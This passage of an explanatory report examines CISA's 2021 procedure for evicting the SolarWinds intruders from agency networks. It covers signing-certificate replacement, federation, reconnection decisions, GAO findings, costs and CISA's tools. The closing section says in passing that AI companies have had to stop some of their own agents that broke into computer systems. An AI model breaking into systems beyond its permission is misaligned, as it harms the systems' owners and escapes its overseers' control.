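CISA did not list the token-signing certificate among the secrets to change either. An agency that kept federation had to learn how to replace it from documents CISA cited, including Microsoft's advice and the Mandiant paper. Both call for replacing the certificate twice, because the stolen one may still work after a single change. AD FS normally allows an overlap between the old and new certificates so that connected services have time to receive the new one.

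Microsoft's procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Regain control of the internal network and block the intruder's access to the signing certificate.
2. Replace the main certificate on the AD FS server immediately.
3. Create a second new certificate as the backup.
4. Send both to the cloud, so that they displace the old ones.
5. Check that the old certificate's digital fingerprint no longer appears there.
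6. Revoke users' refresh tokens.

Unlike the two krbtgt resets, these changes need no ten-hour wait. Burns and colleagues recommended making them in rapid succession, which they called a "double-tap". Microsoft warned that, by default, AD FS makes the backup certificate the main one after five days, which can break logins to any connected service that has not received it. That could happen around the time the agency reconnects to the internet. Turning off automatic replacement prevents this.

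The old certificate may also work outside Microsoft 365. CISA's December 2020 alert listed travel, timecard and file-storage systems among those that commonly accept the same kind of token. Staff have to update each of these, or the intruder can keep forging logins there.

A new certificate also does not remove a federated domain that the intruder has added. In an earlier investigation, Mandiant saw hackers add a domain they controlled to a victim's account, and it suspected they were the same group. Staff need to inspect every domain and the certificate it trusts. If someone altered an existing domain, the log showed who did it but not what had changed.

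### Whether to cut federation

An agency can avoid much of this work by ending federation. Once Microsoft 365 no longer accepts tokens from any outside server, a stolen signing key is useless there. Staff have to convert every domain, because an intruder could use even one remaining federated domain to forge logins for users in the others.

CISA recommended avoiding federation "whenever possible", but told agencies that kept it to revoke any unauthorized or unnecessary trust. According to CISA, Microsoft recommended severing federation between internal networks and the cloud, and managing users either in Azure AD or through an outside identity provider. Moving to an outside provider would follow Microsoft's advice but arguably not CISA's, because Microsoft 365 would still rely on another system to authenticate users.

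Microsoft's wording was less absolute than CISA's summary. In its general advice, Microsoft recommended disabling federation "when possible". For an organization that had lost control of its signing certificate, Microsoft called removing the trust "the highest assurance approach", at least while staff repaired the internal network, and offered replacing the certificate as the alternative. Burns and colleagues focused on replacing the certificate, along with stricter limits on who could reach the AD FS server.

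Cutting federation has several costs:

- **Logins.** Employees need a new way to log in to the cloud, and every other service that relies on AD FS needs reconfiguring.
- **Older programs.** Some internal applications work only with Active Directory accounts, so the agency has to keep running Active Directory too.
- **Staff changes.** If the agency also stops synchronizing accounts, Microsoft warned, new employees may not appear in the cloud directory.
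- **Password rules.** Passwords for synchronized accounts never expire in the cloud by default, because the internal rules normally handle this. Staff have to change a setting to enforce expiry after they disconnect.

Microsoft said that planning a move away from federation requires a detailed understanding of how it would affect the organization's work, and its December 2020 advice did not cover that planning. Few agencies could safely improvise a plan during a three-to-five-day shutdown. An agency that had not prepared would probably do better to replace the certificate twice, finish the eviction and then move away from federation gradually. But if it could not keep the intruder out of the AD FS server, a new certificate would give little protection, and it would be worth accepting more disruption to end federation.

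Microsoft sells the cloud directory that it recommends, but its security argument is sound because an organization that keeps federation depends on an internal server whose theft or misuse can expose every cloud account. Cloud accounts still need protection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024) describes how SVR hackers got into Microsoft by guessing the password of an old test account that had no multifactor authentication. They then used the account's permissions to read senior executives' email.

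### Names and tools since 2021

Microsoft has since renamed Azure AD to Microsoft Entra ID and Azure AD Connect to Microsoft Entra Connect, but the advice has changed less. Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise*, a later version of the 2020 advice, still describes removing federation as "the most assured approach" after an organization loses control of its signing certificate. *Protect M365 From On Premises Attacks* (2026), a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that in August 2026 Microsoft was still updating its article on separating the cloud from internal networks.

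The Mandiant paper also remains in use. A later edition, *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against APT29*, uses the SVR group's older name. *Strategy Guide* (2026), a February post on Google Cloud's security forum, recommends the paper to defenders.

Sparrow is out of date because CISA stopped maintaining it on December 27, 2022 (CISA, 2020). *Untitled Goose Tool Aids Hunt and Incident Response in Azure* (CISA, 2023) announced a broader free tool the following March. Untitled Goose Tool exports login and audit logs from Microsoft's cloud services, along with alerts from Microsoft's security products, and helps staff investigate the cloud services' settings. The Eviction Strategies Tool, which CISA hired the nonprofit MITRE to develop, is only for planning the response, so staff still need something like Untitled Goose Tool to investigate the cloud first.

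Old commands may also fail. Sparrow and many of the commands in the 2021 Mandiant paper use PowerShell packages built for Azure AD, while Microsoft's newer instructions use Microsoft Graph, its current interface for cloud data. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported in 2026 that Microsoft's retirement of the older Azure AD Graph interface breaks a basic part of ROADrecon, another tool for examining cloud accounts. An agency planning an eviction today should test its tools before it disconnects.

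Eviction should also cover account synchronization, as well as federation. *Advanced AD to Entra ID lateral movement techniques* (Mollema, 2025) describes how an intruder can use either one to move from a compromised internal network into the cloud.

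## Reconnecting, verifying and what agencies reported

When the last machines have restarted, the agency is still offline. In eviction step 11, staff check their work before anyone considers reconnecting. CISA gave them five questions:

- Have staff finished every task on every system and account it applies to?
- Have they cut off any machines that still need work?
- Have they installed all critical and high-priority patches, especially on reimaged machines?
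- Do records from the cloud now reach the system where security staff collect and search their logs?
- Can staff monitor the most powerful cloud accounts and the service principals?

Three of the five questions, those about tasks, unfinished machines and patches, cover completed work. The other two are about the cloud and cover what staff will be able to see once the network is back online, but none of the five covers whether the intruder has gone.

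CISA probably singled out reimaged machines because staff set them up from a saved copy of Windows, which may be months old. Reimaging a computer can therefore bring back flaws that staff had already patched.

CISA "highly" recommended a process for verifying each task but left agencies to design it. Checking the systems is safer than asking the people who did the work. If the benefits agency has 4,000 computers and its records show recent restarts on 3,940, staff need to find or block the other 60.

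### A finished task and an absent intruder

An agency could pass every check and still have an intruder, because each task can succeed while another way in remains:

| Task | Evidence that staff did it | How the intruder could still have access |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting krbtgt twice | Every domain controller has the second new key | Malware on a domain controller copied the new key |
| Removing known malware | Fresh scans find none of the known files | A backdoor that no analyst has seen is running on a Linux server |
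| Changing every password | Active Directory shows a recent change on every account | The intruder has a certificate authority's private key and needs no password |
| Fixing compromised applications | The unexplained certificate is gone from the backup program | Staff mistook a certificate on another application for a legitimate one |
| Restarting every machine | Each machine's log shows a recent start | Malware on the disk started again with the machine |

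The checks are much better at exposing an incomplete eviction than at confirming a successful one. For example, if a check finds that one domain controller still has the old krbtgt key, staff know that the controller may accept forged tickets and how to fix it.

### The decision to reconnect

Staff then report to the agency's senior leaders. CISA wanted the report to cover what staff had done, what they still had to do, and the remaining risk, "including assumed residual risk". Residual risk is the risk that remains, and that leaders accept, after the planned work is done. CISA did not define "assumed", but the term presumably covers footholds that nobody has found.

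For the benefits agency, the report might list the 60 missing computers and two old payment programs whose passwords staff were afraid to change. Staff can set a date for dealing with these. The report should also mention that the agency has no cloud logs for part of 2020 and can't recover them, so analysts cannot tell what else the intruder did there.

CISA made reconnecting depend on "senior leadership's confidence in the actions taken" rather than on a technical test, and did not explain why.

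Some of the best evidence of whether an eviction worked appears only after the agency reconnects. While the network is offline, staff can watch for computers trying to contact outside addresses, and a blocked attempt may expose malware. But malware set to activate later makes no attempt during that time, and an intruder outside the network cannot try an old password until the connection is restored. An agency that required proof before reconnecting might therefore never reconnect.

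The other reason is that somebody has to weigh the risk against the harm of staying offline. An engineer at the benefits agency can estimate the chance that a backdoor survived, but the people who run the agency have to decide whether reducing that chance justifies another week of late payments. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), a one-page note from March, had already put the matter to leaders in these terms, telling them to assess how severe the compromise was and what long-term risk they would run if the intruder stayed. It also warned that the intruder might be "deeply burrowed" and that eviction would be costly.

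However, leaders can be confident for poor reasons, because they depend on reports from the staff who did the work, and after five days offline everyone wants to hear that the network is ready. CISA encouraged agencies to hire outside help but did not require an independent review before they reconnected.

The government had used independent reviews in an earlier round of cleanup. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021), held on March 12, an unnamed official said that agencies were in the third week of a four-week remediation. Each compromised agency had to complete a set of tasks and then undergo an independent review, which was meant to give officials confidence that the intruder was gone. Most had finished the review, and the official expected the rest to finish by the end of March.

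Less than six weeks after that call, CISA ordered agencies with Category 3 networks to begin the procedure that became the guidance. It made no exception for agencies that had passed a review in March. CISA did not say the reviews had missed anything, and it may just have wanted more thorough work.

A late discovery can also delay the decision to reconnect. If an analyst finds another compromised administrator account the day before the planned reconnection, staff may have to trace where that account was used, repeat some of the work and report again.

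### Sixty days of tighter control

Once the agency is back online, it has 60 days to give all its administrators dedicated workstations and add several other controls on how they work. At a minimum, the people who run Active Directory already received their workstations during the eviction.

On the benefits agency's map of credentials, one forgotten administrator session put the whole domain at risk. Several of CISA's measures would make such a session harder to exploit:

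- **Credential Guard.** This Windows feature keeps login secrets in a protected area of memory, so an intruder who controls the server cannot easily copy them. CISA warned that some hardware cannot run it.
- **Limits on Remote Desktop.** Only administrators who need it may use it, and normally only from dedicated workstations. This leaves fewer places where someone might forget a powerful session.
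- **Temporary domain rights.** An administrator passes a second login check to get extra rights, which then expire. An intruder who steals the account later finds that it can do much less.
- **Just Enough Administration.** This Microsoft system lets an administrator run only the commands a task requires. CISA wanted agencies to use it for work on domain controllers.

Agencies also remove unnecessary programs, accounts and internet connections from domain controllers. CISA suggested that they consider running all domain controllers on Windows Server Core, a version of Windows without the usual desktop.

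CISA expected this work to disrupt operations and told agencies to plan first, including how they would test for failures. For example, a nightly payment program that runs under a permanent administrator account might stop working when the account's rights expire.

The 60 days fit poorly with CISA's July 16 deadline, which also covered the post-eviction phase. An agency that needed all 60 days would have had to reconnect by May 17, which was 25 days after the order and three days after CISA published the guidance. Under the 90-day rule for later discoveries, such an agency would have had 30 days for everything before reconnection. CISA did not explain how the two timetables fit together. Many agencies would have needed to use the option to send CISA a plan for the unfinished work.

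### Watching for a return

CISA wanted agencies to watch for the intruder during the 60 days and afterward. It said an agency's ability to detect activity in the "hours, days, and weeks" after reconnection was important for verifying that the intruder had stopped. It cited the intruder's "extreme patience" as the reason for extended monitoring and set no end date.

For signs of reinfection, CISA referred agencies to the same table of known techniques they had used for scoping. An intruder who returns with new tools may not match anything in that table, so CISA also recommended behavioral analytics, software that learns what accounts normally do and flags unusual activity. CISA said that combining behavioral analytics with counts of how often each activity occurs is often the only way to notice an intruder who uses real accounts and ordinary administrative tools.

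The new limits on administrators make such software more useful. If administrators may connect to a domain controller only from 12 known workstations, a connection from any other computer needs an explanation, whereas it might have been routine when they could connect from anywhere.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much a quiet period is worth. Suppose that, on the day of reconnection, there is a 30 percent chance that the intruder still has a foothold. If so, staff have a 20 percent chance of noticing something each month. After three months in which they notice nothing, the chance that the intruder is still there is:

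(0.3 × 0.8³) / (0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7) ≈ 18 percent

With good monitoring, the chance that the intruder is still present falls to about 3 percent after a year with no detections. But if poor monitoring gives staff only a 5 percent chance of noticing the intruder each month, the chance that the intruder remains is still about 19 percent after a year. A year without detections under poor monitoring is therefore slightly weaker evidence that the eviction worked than three months without detections under good monitoring.

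Seeing no suspicious activity is even weaker evidence of a successful eviction when the intruder is patient, because staff have almost no chance of noticing activity if a backdoor is left untouched for a year. This group had left malware running on some machines for two years before CrowdStrike found it.

### What agencies reported

Agencies with Category 3 networks also had to report to CISA on the actions they had taken, anything they had left incomplete, and the risk they thought remained. CISA promised a checklist for this through the Homeland Security Information Network, a restricted government site. In the April order, CISA promised to help agencies with their evictions and "confirm the completion of all required actions", an easier task than confirming that the intruder had left.

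The first order had been much easier to check. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, told a Senate committee in March 2021 that every civilian agency that reported using an affected version of Orion had taken it offline within 72 hours of the order's release. He added that the work of rebuilding secure networks was "just beginning" (Wales, 2021, *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*).

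The best public account of the evictions is GAO's January 2022 review of the federal response. In June 2021 CISA was still helping several agencies. By August, GAO found:

- Four agencies had completed pre-eviction, and had either completed the eviction or planned to, "with deviations".
- Four others had completed pre-eviction only and reported that they needed to do no more.

The agencies reported these figures themselves. GAO did not describe the deviations, so the first group is hard to judge. An agency might have delayed changing one password on an old payment program or, far more seriously, kept its network connected to the internet throughout. CISA's order allowed either deviation if the agency documented and justified it.

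GAO's wording also covers planned evictions, so some of the four agencies may not have started theirs by August, a month after the deadline. GAO's figures include no agency that carried out the eviction exactly as written, although CISA had called every step necessary to fully evict the intruder. Either some agencies accepted a real security gap, or CISA's list was stricter than their networks required. People outside the government can't tell which without details of the deviations.

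The other four agencies stopped after pre-eviction, which CISA's order allowed if they found no further activity. They may have been right to stop, but GAO's figures don't show how complete their records were.

The two groups add up to eight agencies, while the White House and CISA had counted nine compromised ones. The totals need not match, because the order covered networks that had run an infected release of Orion, and the intruder had reached some victims by other routes.

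GAO judged that the intruder might still have undiscovered access. It also reported that CISA and some affected agencies were still working on the SolarWinds response in January 2022. In the same review, GAO reported that agencies had completed their response to the Microsoft Exchange hacks, which became public in March 2021, three months after the SolarWinds campaign did.

GAO had no obvious reason to make the evictions look better or worse than they were, but it relied on documents, after-action reports and interviews and did not search the networks itself. Its warning reflects the limits of what agencies could know, and GAO did not identify any remaining attacker access.

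### The inspector general's review of CISA

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, concluded that CISA had become better at detecting and reducing the risks from major cyberattacks since the SolarWinds breach was discovered (DHS OIG, 2023). During the response, though, CISA had lacked adequate staff, secure space and backup communication systems. Defense Daily reported that some of its staff also had limited access to intelligence.

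The missing communications are awkward for CISA, which told agencies to plan their evictions on channels outside any compromised system. DHS OIG's first recommendation in *CISA Made Progress but Resources, Staffing, and Technology Challenges Hinder Cyber Threat* was that CISA prepare backup systems and ways to communicate in case its main networks were compromised. The others concerned secure space, staffing and access to intelligence, and a long-term plan for CISA's data analysis systems. The report's public listing shows all four recommendations as open.

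Staffing matters because CISA had promised to support each eviction and confirm that the agency had finished. Wales told senators in March 2021 that CISA had helped every agency that asked, without delay, but warned that a future attack could overwhelm federal responders unless the government added capacity. The inspector general's summary and recommendations concern CISA's resources, so they provide little evidence of whether any particular eviction worked.

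### The 2024 theft of Microsoft's email

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the SVR's hackers, whom it now called Midnight Blizzard, had broken into its corporate email. The stolen messages included correspondence with federal agencies. CISA responded with *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive dated April 2, 2024, and made it public nine days later (CISA, 2024).

Some customers had shared passwords or other login details with Microsoft by email. According to CISA, the hackers were using information from the stolen emails to get, or try to get, into customers' systems. They had also increased other attacks, and Microsoft reported that some, such as trying common passwords against many accounts, were as much as ten times more frequent in February than in January.

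CISA told agencies to act immediately on any login details they knew or suspected the hackers had. By April 30, those agencies had to reset the login details in the affected applications and search the accounts' logs for misuse. Every agency whose correspondence the hackers had taken also had to work out what the messages contained and assess the harm.

This was a new intrusion. The hackers entered through an old test account at Microsoft and found agencies' login details in Microsoft's email. They did not need access left over from 2020 in any agency's network to do this, but they might have done it even if they still had such access. The theft is therefore not evidence that the 2021 evictions either failed or succeeded.

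In 2024 CISA required new credentials only where an agency knew of or suspected a compromise, whereas in 2021 it had agencies change every password in Active Directory. The narrower response is reasonable because Microsoft could identify the stolen messages and had agreed to tell agencies which ones contained login details, so agencies had a limited set of messages to search. In 2021 nobody had a list of what the intruder had taken from agencies' networks.

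### How CISA closed the directive

CISA closed the SolarWinds directive on January 8, 2026, along with nine others, including the 2024 directive on Microsoft's email. It had never retired so many at once, according to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*. Seven of the ten concerned specific software flaws that CISA now handles through its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which sets deadlines for agencies to patch them.

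The SolarWinds and Microsoft email directives were among the other three that CISA retired. CISA determined that "their objectives were achieved", according to The Record's *CISA sunsets 10 emergency directives thanks to evolution of exploited vulnerabilities catalog*. It also said that the requirements no longer matched current risks and that changes in practice had made the directives obsolete.

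In its announcement, CISA did not say how many agencies had completed an eviction, what deviations it had accepted, or whether anyone had found the intruder again after a network reconnected. Madhu Gottumukkala, CISA's acting director, came closest with a general remark that its staff work every day to "eliminate persistent access". CISA also did not need to establish that the intruder was gone before closing the directive. The original terms from December 2020 allowed CISA to end it once every agency had installed the SolarWinds patch, or through "other appropriate action".

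## Cost, and whether ordinary organizations can do it

In its March 2021 note to leaders, CISA called full eviction "costly, highly challenging, and complex" but gave no cost figure there or in the guidance it published two months later. It told leaders to give their technical staff all the resources they needed, and to consider hiring a company that had evicted sophisticated hackers before.

### What an organization pays for

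The outage is the most visible burden of an eviction. The harm from three to five days offline depends on the organization's work. An audit office can catch up on reading, while a benefits agency pays people late. CISA recommended a thorough risk assessment before the eviction so that leaders would know which critical functions it might interrupt.

Specialist work starts weeks before the eviction itself and takes longer. It requires people who understand Active Directory, Microsoft's cloud, forensics and network routing, and few organizations have staff who cover all four. CISA noted that even reducing the number of machines with direct internet access may require a network engineer who knows how data crosses an agency's trust boundaries.

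The cost of rebuilding machines depends mostly on how many there are. If each takes an hour of a technician's time, five technicians can rebuild 200 machines in a working week. An agency with 50,000 machines would need 250 technicians for five weeks.

Changing every password breaks programs that still have the old one stored, and it is hard to know beforehand how many will break. If an agency has 400 service accounts and 5 percent of the changes cause a failure, staff have 20 broken services to fix in the same few days. The agency then applies stricter administrator controls for 60 days, which means giving each administrator a dedicated computer and testing for and repairing more failures.

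A rough budget for a 200-person company shows how some of these costs compare. All the prices are invented:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost work | 200 people at $400 a day, with half their work lost for four days | $160,000 |
| Outside specialists | Four people at $2,500 a day for 30 days | $300,000 |
| Rebuilding | 230 machines, an hour each at $100 | $23,000 |
| Follow-up | One extra administrator at $500 a day for 60 days | $30,000 |

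The total is $513,000, excluding the cost of any broken services or new log storage. The specialists account for nearly 60 percent of that total. Halving the investigation would save $150,000, compared with $80,000 for halving the outage. For a factory or online shop, which loses sales for every hour offline, halving the outage could easily save more.

### Federal money after the breach

Congress provided more cybersecurity money soon after the SolarWinds campaign became public, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023). The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 gave CISA $650 million to reduce cybersecurity risks. CISA set aside $257 million of that to help agencies monitor their networks and detect intruders on individual computers. The same law put $1 billion into a fund for modernizing agencies' technology,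 including its security. The president's budget for fiscal year 2023 included about $10.9 billion for civilian cybersecurity, 11 percent more than the year before.

None of these totals separates out the cost of evictions. Much of the money was for equipment and services that an agency would have wanted whether or not the SVR had broken in, so the totals aren't even a rough estimate of that cost.

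GAO's figures on logs are more useful. In August 2021 the White House budget office ordered agencies to record far more activity and keep the records for longer. One official told GAO that their agency collected over 7 terabytes of logs a day, kept them for a year, and would have to collect 70 terabytes a day to comply. If it still kept them for a year, its archive would grow from about 2.6 petabytes to about 26. An official at another agency expected to need a team three times as large to handle the extra data.

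An organization that saves money on logging may face higher eviction costs later, because with poor logs it has to assume that more is compromised, which leads to more resets and rebuilding and a longer outage.

### Three British companies that went offline in 2025

Criminals attacked three large British companies in 2025, and the losses give some idea of what a business pays when it has to work without its systems.

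Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems at the start of September, and its factories began a phased restart on October 8. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that estimates the cost of major cyberattacks, put the damage to the UK economy at about £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organizations. Most of it came from lost car production at the company and its suppliers. An espionage victim that does office work can usually postpone a task until the following week, but a carmaker's suppliers may run out of money while they wait.

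Marks and Spencer, a retailer, stopped taking online orders for about six weeks from late April after a ransomware attack. In May it told investors it expected the attack to reduce that year's operating profit by about £300 million, before insurance and savings. The company had to restore damaged systems as well as remove the intruder. Spies generally leave systems working so they can keep reading what is on them.

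The Co-op, which runs food shops and funeral homes, disconnected some of its own systems to stop the attack, so its case is the closest of the three to an eviction. It reported about £206 million in lost sales and an £80 million reduction in profit for the first half of 2025. But it had to act at once, during the attack and while its shops needed stock, whereas an agency following CISA's guidance had weeks to prepare and could choose a quiet weekend.

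These losses are better evidence of what an unplanned shutdown costs an organization that has never practiced working offline than of what a five-day eviction would cost. Dividing them by the number of days offline would not give the cost of an eviction, because a company that plans its outage can build up stock, warn customers and print what it needs, and the worst shortages may not begin within five days.

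### What CISA took for granted

To follow CISA's steps, an organization needs an inventory of its computers and accounts, knowledge of every internet connection, specialists in login systems, stored logs, and someone with the authority to stop work.

Two invented organizations show how much these requirements vary. One is an engineering firm with 200 employees, a single IT manager and an outside company that manages its servers. The other is a hospital with 3,000 employees, patient records in the cloud, and equipment makers that connect remotely to service its scanners.

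| Requirement | Engineering firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Takes about a week, though former employees' accounts may be missing | Takes much longer, because departments buy their own equipment |
| Internet connections | One or two lines, plus the IT company's remote access | Dozens, including links to laboratories, pharmacies and equipment makers |
| Login specialists | None on the staff | A few, who also have to keep the hospital running |
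| Stored logs | Whatever Microsoft keeps by default, and little from the firm's own computers | Better on office computers, and often almost nothing on medical devices |
| Authority to stop work | The owner can decide in an afternoon | Executives need clinicians to judge the risk to patients |

The engineering firm lacks specialists and logs, the two things it most needs for scoping. Its small size partly makes up for this, because it can wipe all 230 machines instead of paying someone to work out which ones the intruder altered. It can also replace every password, certificate and application credential without checking which are suspect. It still has to find every account and connection, and it is most likely to miss those of the outside IT company. If the intruder came in through that company's remote access, wiping the firm's own machines will not keep the intruder out.

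The hospital has more expertise but cannot use it in the same way, because it may not be able to wipe a scanner's computer without the manufacturer, and replacing a stored password could interrupt a connection that a ward depends on. The American Hospital Association posted CISA's guidance (2021) within a week of its release, so hospitals knew about it, but CISA had not written a version for them.

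Disconnecting a hospital from the internet is less drastic than switching off its network. Bedside monitors and servers inside the building could keep working. Doctors would lose access to patient records in the cloud, and might also lose results from outside laboratories and radiologists. This hospital would have to go back to paper to stay offline for five days, though one that keeps records on its own servers might manage without doing so if it prepared enough.

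CISA let organizations avoid full disconnection if they could identify everything the intruder had compromised. This hospital's logs don't contain enough information to do that, so it needs a slower, riskier method.

Federal agencies had many of the same problems. GAO found in 2023 that 16 of 24 agencies needed more staff to respond to incidents, including forensic analysts and teams to hunt for intruders. Six had unfilled jobs in their network monitoring centers. By August 2023, only three of 23 agencies had fully met the logging requirements, and 17 were at the lowest level, which GAO calls "not effective".

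The logging result makes the agencies look somewhat worse than they were, because a single system that falls short keeps the whole agency at the lowest level. One agency had completed 98 percent of the basic requirements and was still at that level. But another estimated that it would need more than nine years to comply without enough money for contractors. This was two years after the eviction deadline, so many of the agencies CISA had in mind probably lacked some of what the procedure required.

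### The 2021 response playbooks

CISA's guidance set out what agencies should do but not how to do it. Two days before its release, President Biden had signed an executive order requiring CISA to write standard procedures for responding to hacks, which CISA issued in November 2021 as the *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks*. The playbooks apply to confirmed malicious activity that officials have declared a major incident or cannot yet rule out as one. They cover preparation, detection, containment, removal, recovery and the work afterward, and include a checklist for preparation.

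GAO examined how 23 agencies had used the checklist. All had completed most of the preparation, but none had finished every item, partly because CISA had left some items vague. For example, agencies had to hold "regular" exercises to test whether they could keep operating and recover their systems, but CISA did not define "regular". Officials at eight agencies cited a government-wide exercise they had joined. Others said their agencies did not require a full test of switching to backup systems and recovering.

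That omission matters for eviction because an agency that has never tested its backup arrangements can only guess whether it could spend five days offline. The playbooks also standardize the process for incidents in general, so they don't specify how long an administrator should wait between two krbtgt resets.

### The Eviction Strategies Tool

CISA's free Eviction Strategies Tool gets closer to the technical work. Its database of countermeasures is called COUN7ER, and the web application that draws on it is called Playbook-NG. A team builds a plan in three stages:

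1. It enters the intruder's techniques, either as entries from MITRE ATT&CK or as a plain description of what happened, and the application finds countermeasures for them.
2. It adds any others it wants from the full database.
3. It reviews the plan and exports it, for example as a Word or Excel document.

CISA said a team could have a plan within minutes. CISA's *Rapid Remediation Playbooks at Your Fingertips* explains that a team can also start from a template or reload an earlier plan. The template for the SolarWinds campaign contains 46 techniques and 58 countermeasures, according to CISA's *Create Playbook from a Template*.

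The full list, in CISA's *Add Additional Countermeasures*, has 152 entries. Many repeat steps from 2021, such as resetting krbtgt twice, clearing DNS caches and revoking Microsoft 365 tokens. Others are for replacing secrets that the 2021 list omitted, such as AD FS server certificates, the secrets of applications and service principals, and the keys shared between domains that trust each other. None of the titles mentions a certificate authority, so a team that suspects its certificate authority's key was stolen also needs another guide.

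Each entry gives staff more detail than the matching line of the guidance. In 2021 CISA told agencies to reimage computers that the intruder had altered. CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host CM0027* (2025) explains what to prepare and what could go wrong, then lists the steps: checking that the clean copy is free of malware, wiping the machine securely, reinstalling its software and adding the missing patches. It warns that saving files from a compromised machine may save the malware too. But it leaves the choice of wiping software to the reader and recommends consulting a security professional for the full plan.

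The matching also depends on what staff have observed. If the engineering firm's logs show only three of the intruder's techniques, the application will match countermeasures to those three. The short plan that results could look complete even though the firm had seen very little of the intrusion.

Two of the templates, both for recovering a compromised Active Directory, avoid this problem because they begin with no techniques. One has 42 countermeasures, mainly for accounts and logins, and the other has 100 broader ones to use afterward. CISA expects teams to edit both lists to suit their own networks. An organization with poor logs would do better to start with these templates and remove what clearly does not apply.

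The team should also check the order of the steps, because the database's numbers don't show it. In 2021 CISA had agencies reset krbtgt near the start and restart their machines near the end, but the database lists restarting servers as number 26 and resetting krbtgt as number 50.

WaterISAC, which shares threat information among water utilities, endorsed the tool in *CISA Adds SharePoint Compromise Template to Its Eviction Strategies Tool* (2026). It says that a ready-made plan saves time in the first hours of a response, and suggests that utilities also use the new template, which has ten countermeasures, to practice. WaterISAC based this recommendation on the tool's features and did not report on an eviction carried out with it, so the notice is weak evidence that the resulting plans work.

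### Cheaper choices

An organization that cannot afford the full procedure, or cannot stop work for it, has several alternatives, but each leaves the intruder more chances than CISA's method would.

Partial isolation suits the hospital best in the short term. Staff block all traffic between the hospital and the internet except to the few destinations that patient care requires, such as the cloud records service. They also turn off remote access for everyone who can do without it. Malware on a ward computer then cannot reach the intruder's server unless the intruder controls one of the permitted destinations. Equipment makers' connections are the weak point, and staff could open each one only while an engineer is using it.

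Partial disconnection is defensible when full disconnection could injure someone, or when there is good evidence that the intruder is confined to one part of the network. It is a poor choice when a full outage would only be inconvenient, because an intruder with stolen administrator credentials may look like an employee using a permitted service.

A **phased rebuild** takes longer and can achieve more. The hospital sets up a new Active Directory with new accounts and clean administrator workstations, then moves departments into it one at a time. No system in the new part accepts logins from the old part. The intruder can still get in if an administrator reuses an old password or copies an infected file across.

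The old network remains compromised until the move is finished, which may take a year, so the hospital has to decide what to move first. The obvious candidates are its most sensitive records and most powerful accounts. A phased rebuild is reasonable if the intruder seems to be stealing information slowly and the hospital can protect its backups, but a year is too long if the intruder might destroy systems.

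The engineering firm could move to a new cloud account and abandon the compromised one. The certificates the intruder attached to old applications and the altered federation settings would have no effect on the new account. The firm would have to reconnect every application and move its email and files. An email domain can belong to only one Microsoft 365 account at a time, so switching it over would also cause a day or two of disruption.

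For a company with a dozen cloud applications, moving to a new account may be cheaper than paying specialists to examine each setting in the old one. A large agency with hundreds of applications would probably find moving harder than cleaning up the old account. The move fails if employees log in to the new account from infected laptops, so the organization has to wipe its computers first. It also has to close the old account or delete its data, because the intruder can still read whatever remains there.

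Some organizations will accept the risk and do little beyond removing what they have found. That can be sensible if the evidence of an intrusion is limited, such as only contact with the SUNBURST domain, and the network holds little that a foreign intelligence service would want. Leaders should document and justify the decision, as CISA required of agencies that deviated from its steps, and record what new evidence would change it.

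Accepting the risk is much harder to justify when other people would bear the harm. If the engineering firm's outside IT company decided not to evict an intruder, it would be accepting a risk for every customer whose servers it can reach.

### How much help CISA can give

CISA has never been able to supply specialists to every organization that needs them. GAO reported that CISA's incident response team helped 14 agencies with staff shortages in fiscal year 2021 and 11 in fiscal year 2022. Even a federal agency with a major incident gets a CISA team only if one is available and the case is urgent enough. CISA may bring in another agency or a private company instead.

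CISA has since lost about a third of its workforce. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees have been fired or have quit since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) reported that CISA's capacity for threat hunting, the search for hidden intruders, had also fallen. In August 2026, several House Democrats asked GAO to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's ability to do its work, saying little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost expertise.

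That month CISA also told its regional staff to stop performing six free assessments for operators of critical infrastructure, Cybersecurity Dive reported. One measured how well an organization could detect, analyze and contain an intrusion, and another measured whether it could keep operating during a ransomware attack. CISA said it was retiring old questionnaires to reduce duplication and would refer operators to its published security goals. Jeff Greene, a former head of CISA's cybersecurity division, said the goals could not replace the assessments, because organizations use the goals to decide where to concentrate and the assessments to measure where they stand. Neither service removes intruders, but the assessments could have shown the hospital which of CISA's requirements it failed to meet before it had to meet them.

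CISA is trying to rebuild. In September 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, said that about 250 new employees were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). The homeland security secretary had promised in June to refill about 600 jobs. In October CISA set out a yearlong schedule for reviewing its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). New employees will also need time to learn a job that depends heavily on experience of past intrusions.

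The centers that share threat information within an industry send warnings but don't usually provide hands-on incident response, according to Axios' *CISA cuts risk exposing small businesses to cyber threats* (2025). The engineering firm should therefore expect to pay a private company for that help. It would be wise to agree on terms before an intrusion, because in a campaign as large as SolarWinds, about 100 other organizations could be looking for the same specialists in the same week.

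## Applying the guidance to a complete AI shutdown

CISA wrote its eviction procedure for human intruders and did not mention AI. Five years later, AI companies have had to stop some of their own agents that broke into computer systems. An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

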